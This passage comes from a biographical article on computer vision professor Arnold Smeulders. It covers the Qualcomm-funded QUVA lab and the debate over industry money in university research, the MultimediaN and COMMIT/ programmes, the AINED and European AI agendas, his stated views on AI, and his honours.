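Qualcomm said at the renewal that the lab had been "given autonomy to develop its own work", free from short-term business goals, but the two sides worked together more closely than that suggests. The University of Amsterdam's 2020 vacancy, *7 PhD positions in computer vision and machine learning*, stated that the university would employ the students and its staff would supervise them, but each student would join a project defined in advance and work on it with experts from Qualcomm. Qualcomm's 2018 article listed one of its vice-presidents, Jeff Gehlhaar, as a champion of the lab alongside the three professors, and said that the two sides exchanged ideas, findings and data "with the intent to commercialize these advancements at scale".

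Some people also worked for both the university and Qualcomm. Snoek was a Qualcomm engineer until the end of 2017. In August of that year, Qualcomm bought Scyfer, which Welling had co-founded and which also had ties to the university (Qualcomm, 2017). By 2018 Welling was a vice-president at Qualcomm as well as a professor. Smeulders is the only one of the three directors not described in these accounts as a Qualcomm employee.

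The projects included compressing video, training a model on data that stays on many separate devices, and making neural networks run within the limits of real hardware, all of which are useful to a maker of phone chips. This doesn't prove Qualcomm chose them, since many academics work on the same problems without its money, and ICAI also lists less immediately useful subjects such as causality and quantum machine learning.

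The QUVA Lab describes its research as "published in the best academic venues and secured in patents". Snoek told Qualcomm that one project, a method for recognising and locating activities in video, had produced three patent applications. These statements do not establish who owned the patents.

In Ad Valvas' *A derailing social discussion is a risk factor*, Frank van Harmelen said that negotiations with companies, including Qualcomm, were basically all about the same thing, and that complete freedom to publish was an absolute condition. Van Harmelen, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit, was setting up a different lab with the Chinese company Huawei. Under the Huawei contract, the researchers send each article to the company first, and the company has a month to apply for a patent before they publish. The delay matters because in Europe an inventor generally cannot patent something that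 is already public. QUVA may well have had a similar clause, but van Harmelen did not say so.

### The argument over company money

Supporters of these labs often point first to the shortage of AI researchers. NL Times' *Dutch universities fear brain drain in AI departments* (2018) reported that Dutch universities feared running out of AI lecturers because most new PhDs left for companies or American universities. Maarten de Rijke, the director of ICAI, expected MIT to use its new billion-dollar centre to recruit the best researchers. A company can pay for doctoral places in Amsterdam that the university could not otherwise offer, and van Harmelen said he hoped this would help keep talent.

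It doesn't necessarily keep them at the university for long. Snoek's CV lists current employers for nine of his former postdocs, not all of whom worked at QUVA. Five work at companies, one of which is Qualcomm. Van Harmelen thought it was fine for a postdoc to join the sponsor after four years, and saw this as part of a university's role.

The University of Amsterdam argues that fundamental and applied research benefit each other, and it credits QUVA with leading the way for many later partnerships. De Rijke and his colleague Esther Smit made the case nationally in *Einde aan een Nederlandse traditie in onderzoek en innovatie* ("An end to a Dutch tradition in research and innovation"), urging the government of Dick Schoof to support large public-private programmes that begin with the market, as well as its own research agenda.

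Smeulders told I amsterdam that Qualcomm would not have started a lab in Amsterdam if it were not in the company's interests. He added that "the unexpected and the unforeseen and the unplanned directions" were more likely to come from independent university research, and that the university had laid the foundations for Euvision. I find this the most persuasive argument for leaving such a lab alone, but it gives a sponsor with a product deadline little reason to do so.

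The opposing worry is that money influences which questions researchers ask and what they feel free to report. In March 2018 the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences warned that companies and organisations increasingly compromise the university research they commission, according to DutchNews.nl's *Academic independence needs to be safeguarded* (2018). Ad Valvas later summarised the academy's 2018 conclusion more mildly, saying that the independence of Dutch researchers was in principle in good shape but that the growth of project funding called for care.

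The Huawei lab caused the most controversy. Huawei paid €3.5 million for it, and the two Amsterdam universities signed the deal despite government warnings, DutchNews.nl reported in *Amsterdam universities signed deal with controversial tech giant Huawei* (2020). In Times Higher Education's *Amsterdam's AI lab seen as test case for Huawei collaboration*, Van Harmelen pointed to the safeguards: the researchers could publish negative as well as positive results, the universities employed them, and Huawei's staff had no access to the servers that held the data.

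The University of Amsterdam's central works council accepted that the Huawei deal was legal and that the universities had consulted the intelligence service. But in *Samenwerking UvA met omstreden Chinees bedrijf Huawei ethisch gezien zeer discutabel*, it asked for an ethics committee to give a public opinion before any such agreement. It objected to Huawei's part in human rights violations in China, so its objection does not apply to Qualcomm. According to van Harmelen, an early description of the work listed "cultural conflicts" among the kinds of text that the software should detect, and the researchers had it removed. This example is relevant beyond Huawei. Freedom to publish would not have solved the problem, because it arose before there was anything to publish.

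Other critics object to industry money in general. Iris van Rooij, a professor at Radboud University, warned that AI industry funding of academic research could distort scientific knowledge. *Open Letter* called on all Dutch universities to reconsider direct financial relationships with AI companies.

### Kepler Vision Technologies

In 2018 Stokman started another company from the group's research, Kepler Vision Technologies. Innovation Origins' *Start-up of the day* (2019) names him and Marc van Oldenborgh as the founders. The company used intellectual property from Snoek and Smeulders and an initial investment from the university's venture arm, according to IXA's *Kepler Vision Technologies secures €1.5M investment to boost healthcare innovation* (2024). Snoek has been Kepler's chief scientific officer since April 2018, and Koen van de Sande, who developed selective search with Smeulders,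 also works there.

The founders began with the technology, then talked to possible customers in several industries and found the most demand in healthcare. Kepler's software analyses camera images from care homes, detects whether a person is standing, sitting or lying down, and alerts the staff if someone has fallen.

In June 2019 the company had thirteen employees and had not yet signed its first client. Stokman hoped that within about five years it would be worth more than a billion euros and have 30% of the market. In 2024 it raised €1.5 million from the regional investor ROM InWest and planned to expand to Britain and the United States, which suggests it was much smaller than he had hoped.

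In its own description in LAB42's *Kepler Vision*, Kepler says that its software reduces false alarms by 99% and that a care home can have one night carer per 100 clients instead of three. *Kepler Vision* does not specify the system used for comparison. The 99% figure also means little without the share of real falls that the software catches, since any alarm can reduce false alerts by going off less often.

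The company also sells a version that runs inside cameras made by the German firm Mobotix. Security Informed (2025) reported that in May 2025 the two companies began testing it on another camera model. Snoek's biography still lists him as Kepler's chief scientific officer.

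## Research programmes, public views, honours and present roles

Smeulders was organising research with companies more than ten years before QUVA opened. He was scientific director of MultimediaN, a national programme on processing and searching digital sound, text, images and video. He later chaired the much larger COMMIT/. In both programmes, universities worked with companies and public bodies, and the government paid about half the cost.

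### MultimediaN

MultimediaN ran from January 2004 to December 2009 on a budget of €32 million, half of it paid by the government. (Mediamatic's profile of Smeulders dates his directorship from 2001, perhaps because planning began then.) The subsidy came from Bsik, a funding round for which the government set aside €802 million in 2003, according to Commissie van Wijzen Kennis en Innovatie's *Advies aan het Kabinet over de resultaten van de totale BSIK-impuls* (2011).

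The programme tried to involve the eventual users from the start. Researchers and users worked together at "work tables" towards a concrete result. "Golden demos" then showed what the research could be used for. Every doctoral project needed an outside party that would use the results and stay involved, and an internal competition encouraged researchers to find commercial applications.

A committee of experts monitored all 37 Bsik projects. In its mid-term review, Commissie van Wijzen ICES/KIS's *Advies van de Commissie naar aanleiding van de Midterm evaluatie* (2008), the committee called MultimediaN one of the most successful and attributed much of its coherence to the scientific director's strong leadership. It said the team had reached its milestones easily and advised it to set ambitious goals from then on. A joint office to present all the Bsik computing projects to the outside world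 never really got going.

The Commissie van Wijzen Kennis en Innovatie gave its final verdict on MultimediaN in *Advies van de Commissie over de voortgangrapportages van de Bsik-projecten over 2009* (2010). MultimediaN had produced nine spin-off companies, many patents and more results on every front than planned, and the committee thought it could be a model for other programmes. Only four of the twelve projects that had just finished received the top rating.

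This is the best independent evidence about Smeulders as an organiser, but it has limits. The committee based its final verdict on the projects' own reports, a monitoring report by two government agencies and a closing interview with each team. It did not judge whether the projects had used their money efficiently. It recommended that outsiders evaluate the long-term effects a few years later. Such an evaluation would have been useful here, since a count of new companies reveals little about how many survived.

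The committee also valued company money for its own sake. BRICKS, a €12 million programme in mathematics and computer science, was exempt from involving companies directly. The committee called the programme's scientific results excellent but expected its effects to be temporary, because the researchers had not persuaded companies to pay. A programme like MultimediaN had an advantage by that standard from the start.

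### COMMIT/

COMMIT/ was partly a continuation of MultimediaN and other Bsik projects. The cabinet asked CPB, the government's economic research bureau, to assess 14 proposals for a €500 million budget. COMMIT/ was one of three that CPB reassessed after revision, according to its *Herbeoordeling van drie projecten ronde selectieve continuering*.

According to CWI (2011), the national research institute for mathematics and computer science, Smeulders had been based there as director of COMMIT since 1 September 2011. He uses the title of chairman. He shared the leadership, since a researcher's page at TU Delft lists that researcher as co-director.

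The budget was €110 million over six years: €50 million from the government, €30 million from universities and €30 million (about 27%) from industry. The industry contribution may not all have been cash, because contributions to programmes of this kind can include staff time.

Counts of the COMMIT/ partners vary. Beeld & Geluid's *COMMIT/ Umbrella for 15 projects* mentions 76 institutions at the kick-off, where Smeulders gave the introduction. He counted 70 partners in 2014, and AI Partners' *Commit* gives more than 130 for the whole period from 2011 to 2017. Growth probably explains some of the difference, and different ways of counting may explain some.

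An advisory board selected 16 of 26 proposals, according to I/O Magazine (2015), although other accounts list 15 projects. Applicants had to show good science, name their partners and explain how they would put the results to use. The board's chairman, Rick Harwig, said it asked "fairly direct, hard questions" and applied a form of industrial management that ordinary doctoral research does not get.

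In one project, a team built a virtual square for the police academy. A trainee officer put on a headset and confronted a group of computer-generated teenagers playing loud music. If the officer was rude, the teenagers became aggressive. The academy liked the tool enough to offer money for new projects. The same team made a game of tag in which light projections on the floor steered the players' behaviour, and a rehabilitation centre became interested in its principles.

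Another project, EWiDS, measured crowds. Visitors to the Nemo science museum in Amsterdam were to wear wristbands with chips that receivers around the building would detect. An app would show how people were spreading through the museum, so visitors could find a quiet room and guards could spot a dangerous crush. TU Delft and the defence and security company Thales also studied whether a crowd's movements reveal its mood, for example whether people who sway back and forth on a square are getting irritated.

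Martijn Mooij of Thales said that for EWiDS, the universities first proposed a general study of how to observe crowds. Thales replied that it wanted to improve its own security products, and suggested using the data to support guards at busy events. He said the researchers were enthusiastic and had not looked at it that way before. He added that a company should leave a university free to work thoroughly and not demand a finished product within six months.

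Harwig understood why academics worried that industry would take over. He proposed that professors take the lead and work with many different companies, whereas QUVA had one sponsor. Having several partners makes it harder for a single company to dominate, though it does less to protect research that no company wants.

The evidence for COMMIT/ is weaker than for MultimediaN. The people I/O Magazine interviewed about the programme all took part in it, and the magazine's publisher, IPN, the Dutch platform for information technology research, counted COMMIT/ among its members. There does not seem to be a published independent evaluation of the whole programme. Dirk Heylen, who led the police project, said his team would have done some of the work anyway on a small scale, but COMMIT/ let it have several researchers work only on the tag game.

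### Speaking for Dutch computer science

From 2007 to 2014 Smeulders chaired IPN, a platform that advises NWO, the national research funder, on computer science. Its members include research schools and university institutes, and it is the field's point of contact for politicians and companies. For about three years Smeulders chaired both IPN and COMMIT/. This overlap may be hard to avoid in a small country, but it helps explain why so many accounts of COMMIT/ come from people close to it.

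He also worked on the government's "top sector" policy, which focused innovation support on selected sectors of the economy, such as water and agriculture. Information technology applied to all of these sectors, and its research agenda had four themes: reliable technology, systems for monitoring and control, an open society, and data. Smeulders says that he and Peter Apers received the ICT Personality Prize for these efforts.

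By 2018 his main affiliation in national policy was ICAI, the network of company-funded laboratories. The University of Amsterdam's *UvA Honorary Medallions for six special UvA staff members* (2021) places him "at the forefront" of ICAI and calls QUVA its first laboratory. QUVA opened in 2015, so ICAI adopted a model he had already helped test. His own share in founding ICAI is less clear, since Maarten de Rijke was its director.

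Smeulders contributed to AINED's 2018 report on a national AI strategy, *AI voor Nederland* ("AI for the Netherlands"), which lists him as ICAI's representative among the initiative's 13 members. Inald Lagendijk and Daniel Frijters represented the government's top team on information technology. The other members came from the employers' federation VNO-NCW, NWO, the applied research organisation TNO and Boston Consulting Group. The report does not identify who wrote which part, so its positions belong to the whole group.

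AINED's central argument was that whoever starts first in AI has the advantage. In most industries, knowledge spreads as staff change jobs and competitors buy the same machines, but a company that trains an AI system can keep both the data and the system to itself. If its system is the best, more people use it, which produces more data and improves it further. A country that waits will therefore find it increasingly hard to catch up, and will depend on how foreign companies and governments weigh profit against ethics.

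AINED argued that the Netherlands was already falling behind, citing a drop in the Dutch share of the world's AI papers from about 3% in 2011 to less than 1% in 2017. It blamed the drop largely on low investment. The share could also have fallen because other countries were publishing much more, so the figure does not show that Dutch research had shrunk.

AINED recommended more university places, better access to public data and clearer rules. It also proposed a world-class research centre based on ICAI's model, with at least 10 industrial laboratories, 300 researchers and 200 students within five years. ICAI and the COMMIT/ foundation helped pay for the report, so the proposal would have benefited some of its sponsors.

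The emphasis had shifted eight years later, when the position paper *Samen, slimmer, sterker* ("Together, smarter, stronger", 13 February 2026) argued that Dutch AI research is strong and that the bottleneck is turning pilots into systems that organisations use every day. It recommended more training, a stronger electricity grid and tying investment to plans for scaling up. It also pointed to adding new data to existing open-source models, which avoids the cost of training one from scratch. That option weakens AINED's argument that latecomers must repeat the leader's work.

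The paper is not government policy, and its main examples come from the Ministry of Defence. The complaint about pilots is not new, since AINED had found in 2018 that most Dutch companies were still planning or piloting AI. Binding rules now come largely from the European Union's AI Act. De Rijke and Smit's appeal to the Schoof government suggests that public funding for programmes like COMMIT/ is no longer assured.

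### The European role

Smeulders also represented ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, in its dealings with the European Union. In that role, he signed the foreword to the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership's *Strategic Research, Innovation and Deployment Agenda* (2020) with eight people from associations for robotics, big data and AI research.

The signatories wrote that AI, data and robotics would shift the balance of power "in the shortest possible time", and that Europe should set the pace for the world. They wanted the partnership to attract private investment and direct public money towards the main obstacles. They promised a "human centric and trustworthy" use of the technology.

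*Partnership on AI, Data, and Robotics*, the joint article that followed in 2022, explains how the five associations founded Adra to represent the private side of a €2.6 billion partnership with the European Commission. The article calls for better skills in industry, large volumes of unbiased and reliable data, and protected settings where companies can test systems before releasing them.

On trustworthy AI, the co-authors say that products must be compatible with European rights and values, and that people will accept products only if they trust them and see their value. They list safety, robustness and dependability among the properties engineers have to ensure, but they set no test for any of these and do not say what should happen if a system is profitable and unsafe. "Trustworthy" therefore describes an aim more than a requirement, though more detail is perhaps too much to expect from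 a short article that presents a partnership.

In his endorsement of the agenda, Peter Werkhoven of TNO, who was also a member of AINED, argued that designers, suppliers and owners should not decide the ethical limits of autonomous systems. He wrote that governments should specify the goals and put a value on the different outcomes, and that scientists and companies should build systems that can reason about them. Nothing indicates whether Smeulders shared this view.

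### His own views on AI

Smeulders has said less about AI policy under his own name. On his homepage in 2014 he compared information technology to electricity, railways, machines and DNA, and called it a powerful driver of innovation throughout science and society. He added that the field also matters in itself because it formalises all knowledge and information. This fits his defence of independent university research in the discussion of QUVA.

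In an undated interview with Amsterdam Data Science, from 2014 or later, Smeulders predicted that deep learning would automate and improve many routine tasks at work and at home. He expected this to come from the large amounts of personal data that phones, cameras and eye scanners were producing, and thought healthcare would benefit in particular. He was right about automation, but the systems that now draft letters and write software learned mainly from text and code that people had already written, rather than from data collected by such devices.

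On 20 February 2018 he discussed the state of the field on a Dutch radio programme. Computable reported him as saying that forty years earlier, scientists had thought computers would need another hundred years to recognise things in a picture. Computers could now estimate the calories on a plate of food, he said, and the same methods worked on sound or on people's clicks on Facebook. But he said they could not yet generalise, or apply what they had learned from one problem to a new one.

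AINED took a similar position that October. It wrote in its report that a program that recognises eye diseases works only for eye diseases, and that parts of the program might be reusable, but automatic transfer of what it had learned rarely succeeded.

This described most products in 2018 fairly well, but it was slightly too strong even then. R-CNN, the detector that used selective search, had already learned general features from one large collection of labelled photographs before its designers adapted it to another task. Within a few years the claim was out of date. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could pick up many new language tasks from a few examples in its instructions, and CLIP was similarly flexible with pictures. In 2026 a single general-purpose model can write software, interpret photographs and work on research problems in mathematics. Smeulders did say "yet", and his anecdote about the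 hundred years is a reason to be careful about predicting what computers will not be able to do.

Smeulders does not appear to have made his own public statement about whether advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. His laboratory profile lists the societal impact of AI among his interests but does not include his opinion on it.

The closest thing is again the joint AINED report, which attributed the image of intelligent machines dominating humans to science fiction writers and Hollywood. It took more seriously the problem of designing self-driving cars and care robots that do what people want when social, ethical or legal values conflict. It also described a single explicit goal as often an oversimplification, because real decisions involve trade-offs, such as between the short and long term, that AI systems could not yet make. Researchers who worry about losing control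 of AI often start from a similar observation about goals, but the report did not infer that risk from it.

### Honours and present roles

The 2017 award from ACM SIGMM is his main international prize. His profiles call it a lifetime award, which is not its official title.

Smeulders has been a member of Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars, since at least 2013. His list of roles at the University of Amsterdam also includes the Royal Holland Society of Sciences and Humanities, a private learned society in Haarlem, founded in 1752, that brings scholars together with people from business and public life. The society is separate from the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, the national academy. His own lists do not include membership of the Academy.

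On 25 June 2021 the University of Amsterdam announced that he was one of six people to receive its Honorary Medallion. It praised his part in the success of the Informatics Institute and called him far ahead of his time in working with companies. The award appears as the De Vries medallion in his laboratory profile and as the Korteweg on the university's *Computer Vision* page, but the name in the announcement is probably the most reliable.

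Smeulders was already an emeritus professor at that time, but the university described him as still active and as an ambassador for ELLIS. In July 2024 the *Computer Vision* page still listed him as the network's envoy to the EU. In November 2026 ELLIS unit Amsterdam's *Researchers* page, which also covers former members, listed him without a role, so he may have given up the post of envoy. His chairmanship of IPN ended in 2014 and COMMIT/ finished in 2017, which leaves emeritus professor as the only title he clearly still holds.
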